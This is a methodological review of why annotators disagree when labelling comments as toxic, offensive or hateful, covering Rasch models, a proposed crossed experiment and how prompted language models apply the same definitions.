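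Next they made sure that annotators' work overlapped. If a batch of comments gets high ratings from people who rated nothing else, the comments may be hateful or the people may apply the label readily, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Each person therefore rated 20 new comments, most of which also went to about three other people, plus six from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal. These overlaps connected all the annotators in one network.

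Finally they fitted this equation:

$$\log\left[\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}}\right] = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that annotator $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, chooses answer $k$ instead of the next lower one. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the comment's hatefulness. The difficulty $\delta_i$ is higher for questions that few comments score highly on, such as the one about genocide, and $\tau_k$ allows for some answers being rarer than others. The annotator's severity is $\alpha_j$. Just as a severe examiner gives fewer marks, a severe annotator finds *less* hatred.

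Take a single yes-or-no question with $\delta$ at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 0. The chances of a "yes" would be:

| Comment | Severe annotator (α = 1) | Lenient annotator (α = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile (θ = 1) | 38% | 73% |
| Milder (θ = −1) | 8% | 27% |

The lenient annotator's odds of saying "yes" are about 4.5 times the severe annotator's for both comments. Suppose one comment gets two "yes" answers from four severe annotators, and another gets two from four lenient ones. A count of votes would treat them as equal. Under the equation, a "yes" is 50% likely when $\theta$ is 1.5 for the first comment and 0 for the second, so the first comment gets a much higher score.

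Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the severity estimates, so most of the variation in them reflects real differences between annotators rather than estimation error. The figure doesn't measure how much a typical label depends on the annotator, because even small differences can be measured reliably. Finding out how much of the variation in labels comes from wording and how much from annotators requires a different kind of experiment.

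The model also assumes that each person applies the same severity to every comment. Someone who was consistently harsh about slurs and relaxed about everything else would look erratic. The researchers excluded people whose answers fitted the model badly, who had extreme severities, who worked too fast or who failed other checks. This left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. Most of the excluded people were probably careless, but the filter could also have removed some people with unusual but consistent views.

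The equation shows why a shared default is invisible. Suppose that every annotator adds an amount $b$ for swearing, and let $x_n$ be 1 if comment $n$ contains a swearword and 0 if it doesn't. The right side becomes

$$(\theta_n + b\,x_n) - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Because the extra term belongs to the comment, the fitted score will be $\theta_n + b\,x_n$, and every severity will stay the same. Comments with swearing will therefore look more hateful. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that ratings can be highly reliable because people agree on a biased assessment.

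### When severity depends on the target

Researchers can use the same model to find some differences in weighting if they let severity vary with the type of comment. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, estimated each annotator's severity twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. They compared the two estimates for 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds.

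The typical Black annotator's odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. So if a rating had a 50% chance when the comment was about white people, it would have a 59% chance from the Black annotator and a 49% chance from the white annotator when the comment was about Black people. Annotators varied widely within both groups, and most individuals showed no clear lean, which is unsurprising because nobody rated more than 26 comments.

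This difference did not show up in alpha. Black annotators agreed among themselves about as much as white annotators did, and about as much as all annotators together.

More flexible models don't need researchers to name the groups in advance. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) uses the data to sort annotators into clusters, each with its own scale of how severe the racism in a text is. The model can therefore represent annotators who disagree about which texts are worse, as well as about where to draw the line.

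### Words, traits and combinations of the two

Most of these studies examine a few annotator traits or a few kinds of post. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) combined annotators' traits with more than 300 text features, such as counts of slurs and proper names, across four existing datasets. They also tested combinations of traits and features to see whether a feature mattered more to some people than to others. Their model gave each annotator and each comment its own baseline and pushed weak effects towards zero, so that only fairly clear ones remained.

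In POPQUORN, a set of 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 people had rated for offensiveness, seven effects remained. Five concerned the text alone. One of the other two was that the number of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. If this is right, a project with mostly older annotators would produce labels that depend more on hateful words, even with the same definition.

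No annotator trait had a surviving effect of its own in POPQUORN or in the Measuring Hate Speech data. Annotators did differ in severity, but the individual baselines already absorbed those differences, and traits such as age, gender or race didn't clearly predict the baselines. Traits sometimes mattered in combination. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among the most conservative, but higher ratings among the most liberal.

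The age result needs confirming before anyone relies on it. The analysis was exploratory, and only the effect of words with negative sentiment appeared in both of these datasets. Maurer and colleagues also split the annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two similar halves. Only about half of the effects that survived in one group also survived in the other, even though both groups had rated the same comments under the same guidelines.

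In the fourth dataset, which Kumar and colleagues had collected, the most consistent predictors of people's toxicity labels were whether they were fine with seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. Maurer and colleagues take this as a reason to collect attitudes towards specific comments. But asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking whether it is toxic, so these answers do little to explain why people chose a label.

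### Bringing annotators' own experience to mind

A trait such as migration status may affect how annotators label only when they are thinking about it. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested this with 104 annotators and 30 invented posts about immigration, religion, and gender or sexuality. About half of the annotators had personal experience of their assigned topic, and the rest did not. Within each group, some went straight to labelling. The others first read about a local dispute and had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own connection to the issue. The system turned the conversation into a first-person story, which they could reread while labelling ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

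| Measure | No interview | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Labelled "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Spread of labels per post (entropy, in bits) | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |

The interview made people rate the posts as more harmful on average and disagree slightly more, as measured by entropy. Entropy would be 0 if everyone chose the same label and about 2.32 if all five labels were equally common. Personal experience of the topic made no significant difference to harm ratings.

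Munir and colleagues chose the hardest cases. Every post had to look like ordinary opinion on a first reading, contain no slurs or open threats, and plausibly read differently to people with experience of the group. They describe their effect sizes as an upper bound on what the method would achieve with ordinary hate speech. The very low alphas also result from this choice.

The interview may have worked partly by signalling what the researchers wanted. People who have just talked about discrimination may feel expected to find it in the posts. Munir and colleagues argue that the wider spread of labels counts against this, but the spread would also widen if some people responded to the hint and others ignored it. The immigration posts went to 60% of the interviewed group and 45% of the other group, which could distort the overall averages. However, 25 of the 30 posts got higher harm ratings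 after interviews, and this post-by-post comparison doesn't depend on how the posts were distributed.

In a sample of 240 written explanations, annotators who had no interview beforehand relied on the literal wording alone 41% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those who had one. If all the annotators had gone straight to labelling, their default of reading literally would have looked like part of the task.

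### Legitimate perspectives or poor specification?

Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. Some, who call themselves perspectivists, regard different labels as legitimate readings from different social positions and want classifiers to learn the whole range. The Measuring Hate Speech project changed its wording in that direction. In the original version of its paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, the researchers called differences between annotators a "survey interpretation bias" to eliminate, but in the revised version they called them perspectives. Sachdeva and colleagues likewise avoid the word "bias" because it suggests that a correct label exists.

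There is a good case for perspectivism in descriptive annotation, which asks about people's own reactions. But perspectivists need a way to tell insight from noise. Munir and colleagues count lower agreement as a success, yet confusing instructions would also lower it. They checked that interviewed annotators weren't rushing or writing less, which makes inattention unlikely but doesn't show that the new readings were better.

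The opposing view is that much of the disagreement comes from badly specified tasks. Röttger and colleagues' full guidelines removed most of that disagreement, which is hard to explain if the annotators' values determined their labels. That result doesn't show that the guidelines were right, though, since annotators can consistently apply a rule they think is bad.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that how much the labeller matters depends on the harm category. Offence is individual, because only the reader knows whether a text offended them. Hate speech, in their view, depends on stereotypes shared across a society, so a text can be sexist whether or not a given reader minds. Treating every answer as equally valid would give equal standing to every position on racism or sexism. They recommend labelling offence and hate separately and asking annotators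 whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group.

They don't think better instructions would be enough, however, because people without the relevant experience may fail to recognise a stereotype no matter how good the guidelines are. They therefore recommend recruiting annotators who have that experience and involving experts throughout. They admit that projects may not know who the right people are or be able to find them, and that belonging to the targeted group doesn't guarantee competence.

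The distinction between offence and hate speech is useful because it separates questions that a single undefined word can conflate. But the proposed test needs more work. A comment that quotes a stereotype to condemn it still refers to one, and a plain statement of hatred may not refer to any. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a stereotype in a particular society, and Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and need continuing negotiation with the communities concerned.

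One comment in the Measuring Hate Speech data shows how much depends on that decision. The writer claimed that women don't need to be funny because they can have sex without being funny. In Sachdeva and colleagues' analysis, women found the comment more insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally said it was not hate speech. A perspectivist could accept both results. By Cercas Curry and colleagues' standard, the stereotype makes the comment hate speech, so most of the women and men made the same mistake. That shared mistake would raise their measured agreement.

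## How can one tell whether the definition, the label word or the annotator made the difference?

The crowdworkers who called sarcastic comments "toxic" more readily than "offensive" always saw each word with its own definition. The word, the definition or some workers' particular dislike of sarcasm could have caused the difference. An experiment could separate these causes by showing some annotators the word "offensive" with the definition written for "toxic", and others the reverse. Nobody appears to have tried this with people labelling harmful comments.

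### What each explanation predicts

| If the difference comes from | New definition, same word | New word, same definition | Definitions under a neutral name | Words without a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels differ between definitions | Both words give similar labels |
| The label word | Labels stay the same | Labels change | Both definitions give similar labels | Labels differ between words |
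| The annotators | No change beyond luck | No change beyond luck | No change beyond luck | No change beyond luck |

The last row applies when annotators are randomly assigned to versions. If the annotators are the cause, people who see the same version will label differently, and the labels from two pools of annotators will differ even with identical instructions.

Several causes could act together. For example, a definition might matter only when it contradicts what people already think the word means. In the original data, the same five workers answered all the questions about a comment, so a difference between annotator pools can't explain why the answers for "toxic" and "offensive" differed. Individual workers could still matter if only some of them distinguished the two words. When two datasets come from separate pools, the annotators alone could explain the whole difference.

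### A crossed experiment

The experiment needs three label words ("offensive", "toxic" and "category A"), each paired with the definition for "offensive", the definition for "toxic", or no definition. "Category A" without a definition would be meaningless, which leaves eight combinations. Each combination goes to a separate group of annotators, or arm, and a computer assigns annotators to arms at random. All arms label the same comments in the same layout.

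When the label is "category A", annotators have little to go on except the definition. The name doesn't include the word "offensive", but it isn't perfectly neutral, since annotators may well think of that word themselves when they read "hurtful, derogatory or obscene".

The study arms without a definition show what people take each label word to mean by default. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues call for a study like this because insults and name-calling were associated with all three labels in their data, and they suspect that those traits may be what people think of as harm.

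Each annotator should see only one category. When annotators see two, they may use one label to mark a contrast with the other, and it is hard to predict whether this will make them use a label more or less often. In the 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, annotators called 40% of tweets offensive when both labels appeared on the same screen, and 34% or 35% when the labels appeared on separate screens. Kern and colleagues later found the opposite in their own work. However, showing each annotator one category can't reveal how the same person would separate "toxic" from "offensive", which matters to projects that ask about both.

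*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested swaps like these on language models. It reassigned the definitions in three sets of rules for coding political texts so that no category kept its own, and repeated this ten times per dataset because the result could depend on which name got which definition. On news reports about protests, the model Mistral-7B chose the original category for 56% of texts and followed the reassigned definition for 11%. People may behave quite differently. The model also had to choose among eight categories whose names contradicted their definitions, while a person who reads the toxicity definition under the word "offensive" may not notice the mismatch.

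The model studies also show that a label swap can be incomplete. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) renamed the categories but left some of the old names in the instructions and definitions. With human annotators, the old word could also remain in the title of the job, the practice examples or the qualifying questions, so researchers would have to replace it there too.

Some annotators will skim or skip the definition. Researchers can check for this by asking at the end which definition people saw, but they should report the results for everyone first. Careful readers may differ from careless ones in other ways, and dropping people who answer incorrectly undoes part of the random assignment.

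### The model

Suppose the question is whether the definition changes how much sarcasm counts. For the four arms that combine the two words with the two definitions, a mixed logistic regression would look like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{logit} P(y_{ij}=1) = {} & \beta_0 + \beta_D D_j + \beta_W W_j + \beta_F F_i + \beta_{DW} D_j W_j \\
& + \beta_{DF} D_j F_i + \beta_{WF} W_j F_i + \beta_{DWF} D_j W_j F_i \\
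& + a_j + s_j F_i + c_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is the log odds that annotator $j$ applies the label to comment $i$. $D_j$ is ½ if the annotator saw the toxicity definition and −½ if they saw the definition of "offensive". $W_j$ codes the label word the same way. $F_i$ is 1 for a sarcastic comment and 0 for a plain one. The ½ and −½ coding makes the definition's effect an average over the two label words, and vice versa.

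| Term | What it answers |
|---|---|
| $\beta_D$, $\beta_W$ | Does the definition, or the word, make people readier to label plain comments? |
| $\beta_F$ | Do people label sarcastic comments more often than plain ones, averaged over the arms? |
| $\beta_{DF}$ | Does the definition change how much sarcasm counts? |
| $\beta_{WF}$ | Does the word change how much sarcasm counts? |
| $\beta_{DWF}$ | Does the definition's effect on sarcasm depend on the word above it? |
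| Spread of $a_j$ | How much do annotators differ in how readily they label plain comments? |
| Spread of $s_j$ | How much do annotators differ in the weight they give sarcasm? |
| Spread of $c_i$ | How much do comments differ for reasons other than sarcasm? |

The remaining term, $\beta_{DW}$, allows the definition's effect on plain comments to differ between the two words. The neutral name would add a level to $W$, and the missing definition would add one to $D$.

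Researchers often leave out the annotator and comment terms. Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression studies of harmful-language labels, none of which gave each annotator a separate baseline. Maurer and colleagues did, and they suggest this may explain why they found no effect of annotator traits alone in POPQUORN, although the dataset's creators had reported some.

To estimate $s_j$, researchers need each annotator to read a fair number of sarcastic comments. The average worker in the original data probably saw only two or three, which is far too few. An experiment can fix this by making half the comments sarcastic.

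### An invented example

None of the following numbers come from real annotators. Each percentage is the share of judgements in which annotators applied the label. Each sarcastic comment has a matching plain one.

| Word | Definition | Sarcastic | Plain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Offensive | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Offensive | Toxic | 32% | 20% | 12 points |
| Toxic | Offensive | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
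| Toxic | Toxic | 38% | 23% | 15 points |

The gap is the weight of sarcasm in that arm. To find what the definition adds, hold the word still:

- Under "offensive", changing the definition raises the gap from 2 to 12, which is 10 points.
- Under "toxic", it raises the gap from 4 to 15, which is 11 points.
- The average is 10.5 points.

To find what the word adds, hold the definition still:

- With the "offensive" definition, changing the word raises the gap from 2 to 4, which is 2 points.
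- With the "toxic" definition, it raises the gap from 12 to 15, which is 3 points.
- The average is 2.5 points.

An ordinary study has only the top and bottom rows. It would find that sarcasm counted for 13 points more in "toxic" than in "offensive", but could not divide the 13 points into 10.5 and 2.5.

The definition may not matter this much for all content. On plain comments, changing either the definition or the label word raises the share of labels by an average of 2.5 points.

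Percentage points can mislead when one version makes annotators more likely to label every kind of comment. Suppose a new definition raises the share of plain comments labeled from 5% to 20%, while the odds for sarcastic comments stay 1.5 times the odds for plain ones. The gap grows from 2.3 to 7.3 percentage points, although the relative effect of sarcasm hasn't changed. The logistic model avoids this problem because it works with odds. In the main example, the odds ratios for sarcasm are 1.14, 1.88, 1.26 and 2.05, from top to bottom. Changing the definition multiplies the odds ratio by about 1.64, and changing the word multiplies it by about 1.10. In this example, the definition therefore matters more than the word on both scales.

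The four arms also don't show whether the toxicity definition made people count sarcasm or the other definition made them ignore it. Another arm, in which annotators see only the word "toxic", would help distinguish the two. If its gap were 15 points, the toxicity definition would have added nothing to what people already thought, and the other definition's words "hurtful, derogatory or obscene" would have drawn their attention away from sarcasm. If its gap were 4 points, the toxicity definition would have led people to give sarcasm more weight.

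With 500 judgements behind each of the eight percentages, or 4,000 in all, the margin of error for either effect would be about 5 points. The definition's effect would be clear, but the label word's effect, at 2.5 points, would be too small to distinguish from zero. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 36,000 judgements. A study of ordinary size could therefore show that the definition matters but provide almost no evidence about whether the label word does.

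### Adding annotators who weigh sarcasm differently

Now suppose that half of all annotators mind sarcasm and half don't, and that in every arm the gap is 10 points above the arm's average for those who mind and 10 points below it for the rest. In the bottom row of the table, the gap is then 25 points for those who mind and 5 for those who don't. If both groups are equally common in every arm, the table doesn't change, and the definition still adds 10.5 points.

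But chance may not split people who mind sarcasm evenly between the arms. If they make up 60% of the annotators in the two arms with the toxicity definition and 40% in the other two, the gaps become 0, 14, 2 and 17. The definition then seems to add 14.5 points, but four of those points come from the uneven split.

Recruiting more annotators would reduce the error from these differences between people, but collecting more judgements from the same annotators would not. With 25 annotators per arm, differences like these add an error of about 2 points (one standard deviation) to the definition's estimated effect. With 100 per arm, they add about 1. It is therefore better for 400 people to read 10 comments each than for 100 people to read 40, provided that some annotators read enough to estimate how much individuals differ. A regression that leaves out $s_j$ ignores this error and will make the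 definition's effect look more certain than it is.

Differences in annotators' severity, which a Rasch model estimates, distort the gap less because it compares judgements by the same people, and a strict annotator marks fewer comments of both kinds.

Researchers could also compare the spread of $s_j$ between definitions. If annotators differ more about sarcasm when they read "likely to make readers want to leave" than when they read "hurtful, derogatory or obscene", they are probably interpreting the first phrase in different ways, even if the average stays the same. To look for differences between populations, researchers could recruit two pools, such as crowdworkers and moderators, and divide each at random among all the arms.

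### Pairs of comments that differ in one feature

Sarcastic comments may also be shorter, more political or ruder than other comments. To find out what effect sarcasm has by itself, researchers can write two versions of a comment that differ only in whether they are sarcastic. "The mayor's plan won't fix the buses" could become "Oh sure, the mayor's plan will fix the buses". The topic, the target and the opinion stay the same. Each annotator should see only one version, or they may guess what the study is about.

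The sarcastic version probably also sounds more contemptuous. A third version, such as "The mayor's stupid plan won't fix the buses", would test whether contempt without sarcasm has the same effect. People who don't know the purpose of the study should check the versions before anyone labels them, because the writers may miss differences that others notice.

Imperfect pairs do less harm to the main comparison than one might expect, because annotators in every arm read the same pairs. If the gap grows under the toxicity definition, the definition caused the growth. It remains uncertain whether the definition increased the weight annotators gave to sarcasm or to contempt.

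Edited pairs can't show how often a feature matters in practice, because real comments mix features in uncontrolled ways. They can show that annotators respond to a feature, but not why.

### Finding out what a nested term meant to people

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues suggested that annotators treated threats as a sign that readers would want to leave. Researchers could check this by asking annotators how they understood "want to leave". This is best done after labelling is finished, since the question may make annotators settle on a meaning. Asking them to define the phrase will mostly produce paraphrases, so researchers could instead show them a few new comments and ask which would make readers want to leave, and why.

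The answers are most useful when researchers compare them across the study's arms. For example, annotators who say that threats drive readers away may have used this idea while labelling. If so, they should label threats more often than other annotators do under the toxicity definition, but not under the other one. If they label threats more often under both definitions, they probably just object to threats.

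Annotators may still invent an interpretation afterwards to fit the labels they gave. To avoid this, researchers can ask a separate group to rate how likely each comment is to make readers want to leave, without labelling anything toxic. If sarcastic comments score no higher than plain ones, the annotators can't have been using sarcasm as a sign that readers would want to leave. If sarcastic comments do score higher, that explanation remains possible, though the ratings might only reflect a general dislike of the comments.

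Changing one phrase at a time would test the idea more directly. The two definitions share almost no words, so the 10.5 points in the example could come from any part of either. Two more groups of annotators could use edited versions of the toxicity definition, one without the clause about leaving and the other with that clause but without "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". If sarcasm loses its extra weight only in the group without the clause about leaving, that clause was responsible.

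### Written reasons and interviews

Annotators can also write a sentence explaining each label, which can reveal differences that the labels don't show. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected explanations for natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In about 13% of their items, annotators gave the same label but had understood the text differently. If that happens with harmful comments, two annotators may count as agreeing that a comment is "toxic" even though one chose the label because of the sarcasm and the other because of a swearword.

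On the same kind of task, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that two annotators who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label. This doesn't show that the reason came first, because people who choose a label and then justify it would produce the same pattern.

Written reasons have two other weaknesses. Annotators may copy the definition ("it's rude"), which doesn't show what they noticed. Having to write a reason may also make them more careful. Asking a random half of the annotators in each arm for reasons would show whether the request changes the labels.

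When annotators are randomly assigned to definitions, researchers can compare how often people mention sarcasm under each one, so they don't have to rely on any single person's stated reason. If a definition makes sarcasm affect the labels more and also leads more people to mention it, annotators probably noticed what they were doing. If sarcasm affects the labels more but no more people mention it, annotators may be responding to it without recognising it, or calling it something else.

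In a think-aloud interview, a person labels comments while telling a researcher what they are thinking. Interviews are good for finding interpretations that researchers didn't think to ask about, such as someone taking "leave a discussion" to mean that a moderator removes the comment's writer. They are slow, so a study may include only a dozen, which is too few to show how common an interpretation is. Someone with a researcher listening may also study the definition more closely than a worker paid by the comment, so interviews will tend to exaggerate the definition's influence.

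### Labelling the same comments twice

If annotators label a comment differently when they see it again, at least some of the disagreement between them doesn't come from settled views. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking for this by showing annotators the same comment again, because annotators who disagree with each other can still be consistent with themselves. To the authors' knowledge, no earlier hate speech project had done this.

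*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's agreement with themselves and with others on a different task, identifying techniques of social influence in texts. The alpha between two rounds of labels from the same person averaged 0.44, while the alpha between different people was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. People agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with others, so a good part of the disagreement between people may have come from individuals labelling inconsistently. Their labels may also have changed through learning, because they did a lot of labelling between the two rounds and could have changed their minds for good reasons.

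In the crossed experiment, annotators in each arm could label some comments again after a few weeks. If a definition makes them more consistent with themselves, it has probably reduced their doubt about where to draw the line. If they were already consistent but agree more with each other under one definition, that definition has brought their differing views together. Annotators who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Neither consistency nor agreement shows what annotators were looking for.

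### Separating doubt from disagreement

Repeat labelling takes weeks, but people can report doubt as they label. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark a range on a toxicity scale instead of a single point. A wide range means the person would accept many ratings. Chen and Zhang call this ambiguity, a term that covers any doubt an individual has, whether it comes from a vague definition or missing context. When people mark narrow ranges in different places, they are each sure of their own answers but disagree with one another.

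Chen and Zhang measure ambiguity as the average width of the ranges people mark. They measure disagreement as the overlap expected by chance minus the actual overlap. The actual overlap is the share of one person's range that another person's range covers, and the overlap expected by chance is the width of the other person's range. On a scale from 0 to 1, if two people mark 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.1, the ranges don't overlap, and disagreement is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If they mark 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.6, the overlap is 83%, and disagreement is 0.6 − 0.83 = −0.23.

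In the experiment, five people rated each of 50 Wikipedia comments in each version of the task. One version added the comment that the writer was replying to. Another added five guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements.

On the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. On the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. Each tenth is only five comments, and Chen and Zhang picked them for their extreme scores in the same round they used as the baseline. New raters would probably have given less extreme scores even without help. But that would have happened with both kinds of help, so it doesn't explain why only context significantly reduced ambiguity and only the guidelines significantly reduced disagreement. The best evidence comes from all 50 comments, where context still reduced ambiguity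 but the guidelines had no significant effect.

They also simulated giving each comment the kind of help that its scores called for. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

Context seemed to raise disagreement by 3.5% overall, though this did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Part of the increase may come from the formula. If two people place ranges of width 0.6 at random on the scale, the ranges will overlap by about 78% on average, because neither can extend past the ends. The formula assumes only 60%, so it counts some of the chance overlap between wide ranges as agreement. As context narrows the ranges, this false agreement shrinks, and measured disagreement rises even if nobody has changed their view.

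The content of the guidelines may explain why they helped so little. One was "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", which replaces one undefined word with two others. Another excluded statements about policies rather than people. That rule is easier to check but covers few comments.

The crossed experiment would be more useful if annotators also gave ranges. A vague definition should widen everyone's range, while a nested term with two distinct meanings should produce two clusters of narrow ranges. But if everyone shares the same unintended idea of toxicity, their ranges will be narrow and close together, as they would be if the definition had worked.

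### Sorting the variation into sources

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for all of these differences. They treat each label as a measurement that depends on the comment, the annotator and the occasion, and they allow annotators to have different views of the right answer. They illustrate four sources of variation with invented cases in which two people judge twice whether a remark is offensive:

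| Source | Remark | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | "You're being ridiculous." | One says yes twice, the other no twice, and both stand by it |
| An ambiguous remark | "Oh, that's just perfect." | Both change their answers |
| A lasting tendency | "Whatever you say, boss." | Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps missing it |
| A passing lapse | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | One slips once and later rejects that answer |

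The labels alone can't separate the first case from the third, because in both, one person answers yes twice and the other answers no twice. Chew and colleagues' solution is to ask people later whether they still endorse their own answers. That works for a slip, but someone who doesn't recognise sarcasm may well miss it again on review. Asking directly whether the remark was sarcastic would be a better test.

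In the crossed experiment, lasting tendencies correspond to $a_j$, and $s_jF_i$ covers only the differences in interpretation that concern sarcasm. An idea of toxicity that everyone shares would be part of the comment's own score, as in a Rasch model.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to 500 natural language inference items. Four annotators had labelled the items and given reasons for their labels. Two months later, they had judged whether each label and reason made sense, without knowing whose it was. The chance of approval varied about as much between judges (variance 1.16) as between items (0.94). It also varied with who had labelled the item and who was judging it, as a pair (0.23), which the researchers took as a sign that some people understand texts in similar ways. They conclude that assuming several valid answers suits this task better than assuming a single true one.

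That conclusion rests on only four annotators, who can't show much about how annotators in general vary. A judge who approves of everything also adds to the variance between judges, even without interpreting the texts differently. The 16 pairings must include the four in which people judged their own work, and a tendency to approve of one's own reasoning would look like shared understanding between a labeller and a judge. The estimate for passing lapses is even weaker, because the two "trials" in that analysis are two ways of scoring the same original label.

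Chew and colleagues call for more annotators and true repeat judgements, and they acknowledge that people may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines. Their framework has no term for the definition, and their case study couldn't have estimated one because it didn't vary the instructions. Collecting repeat judgements in every arm of a crossed experiment that varies the definition would allow that estimate, and would show whether a new definition reduces people's doubts or changes their interpretations.

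## What do language models and classifiers make of the same definitions?

Instead of paying people to label comments, someone can paste a definition of "toxic" into a language model's prompt or run a classifier that somebody else has trained. The prompted model processes the definition together with the comment, while the classifier learns only from labels that people chose after reading the definition. Prompted models repeat definitions fluently, but adding one changes their labels unpredictably, and often no more than changing the format of the task does. Trained classifiers can miss things that their dataset's definition names.

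### ChatGPT on the crowdworkers' comments

Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, the 3,481 comments that crowdworkers had labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, along with the same three definitions. They reported that it matched the workers' majority label about 80% of the time. The model is long out of date, and even in 2023 the figure was less impressive than it sounds, because most of the comments were harmless.

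The table covers the prompt that asked for a plain yes or no. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Label | Accuracy | Share of the workers' "yes" comments that ChatGPT found | Share of ChatGPT's "yes" comments that the workers confirmed | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 87% | 34% | 45% | 88% | 0.32 |
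| Offensive | 82% | 55% | 67% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Toxic | 75% | 86% | 47% | 77% | 0.44 |

ChatGPT had its highest accuracy on "hateful", but a program that always answered "no" would have been slightly more accurate. ChatGPT found only a third of the comments that the workers called hateful, and its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was lowest for that label. Its kappas were roughly in line with the workers' agreement with one another, which was below 0.5 for every label.

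Another prompt asked for a yes or no and then an explanation. With this prompt, ChatGPT treated "hateful" and "offensive" almost as subsets of "toxic":

| | Workers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 404 | 666 |
| Offensive comments | 862 | 1,176 |
| Toxic comments | 803 | 1,583 |
| Hateful comments also labelled toxic | 75% | 99% |
| Offensive comments also labelled toxic | 72% | 97% |
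| Labelled offensive only | 196 | 31 |

This is a sensible way to read the definitions, because a hurtful or derogatory comment is nearly always rude or disrespectful too. The 240 comments that the workers labelled offensive but not toxic are therefore harder to explain than ChatGPT's 36. The difference may be partly due to the set-up. ChatGPT got one category per prompt, while the workers answered all three questions about a comment together and may have used the labels to mark contrasts.

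ChatGPT's explanations mostly repeated the definitions. Across 3,470 comments, "a targeted group" appeared 2,388 times in the explanations about hate, and "make readers want to leave" 2,022 times in those about toxicity. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the decisions followed the definitions, though they also wrote that ChatGPT had "parroted" the prompts. Parroting seems the safer description, because the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation. The model generates text in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

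A few of ChatGPT's explanations do contain a guess at what a nested term means. It labelled a comment that dismissed a news report as completely false, with the hashtag "fakenews", as toxic, with the explanation that the dismissive tone would discourage further discussion. Its explanation for labelling another comment offensive was partly that "scared" was supposedly a derogatory word. It labelled a comment calling a politician a traitor as not hateful, with the explanation that the comment attacked one person and not a group. This follows the definition, but Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT didn't always apply the rule.

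Asking ChatGPT for an explanation changed its labels. Under the same definition, it labelled 666 comments hateful when asked to explain and roughly 300 (calculated from the first table) when not. Li and colleagues also tried asking for a score from 0 to 1. For "toxic", agreement with the workers kept improving as the cut-off rose to 0.9, so ChatGPT may have differed from the workers mainly in applying a lower threshold for toxicity.

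All five prompts in the study included the same definitions but asked for different kinds of answers, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT used the definitions or went by the ordinary meaning of the label words. They also don't support the claim for which Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite the study, that more detail about how to identify each category makes ChatGPT more consistent.

### With and without a definition

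In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) ran the missing comparison on the same comments. Their 16 prompts for labelling toxicity combined four choices: with or without the definition, full length or shortened, asking for a label or a score, and with or without an explanation. They tested three models from 2023. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for three of those choices.

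| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the definition | +3.7 | −1.6 | −7.2 |
| Shortening the prompt | −4.2 | −6.9 | −8.2 |
| Asking for a score, not a label | −5.4 | −6.3 | +20.1 |

The definition helped only ChatGPT. Shortening the prompt makes a useful comparison, because the researchers checked that the short versions kept all the information in about half the words. In all three models, this supposedly neutral change moved accuracy by more than the definition did. (The PaLM 2 figures for definitions are also identical to those for explanations, so one pair may be a copying error.)

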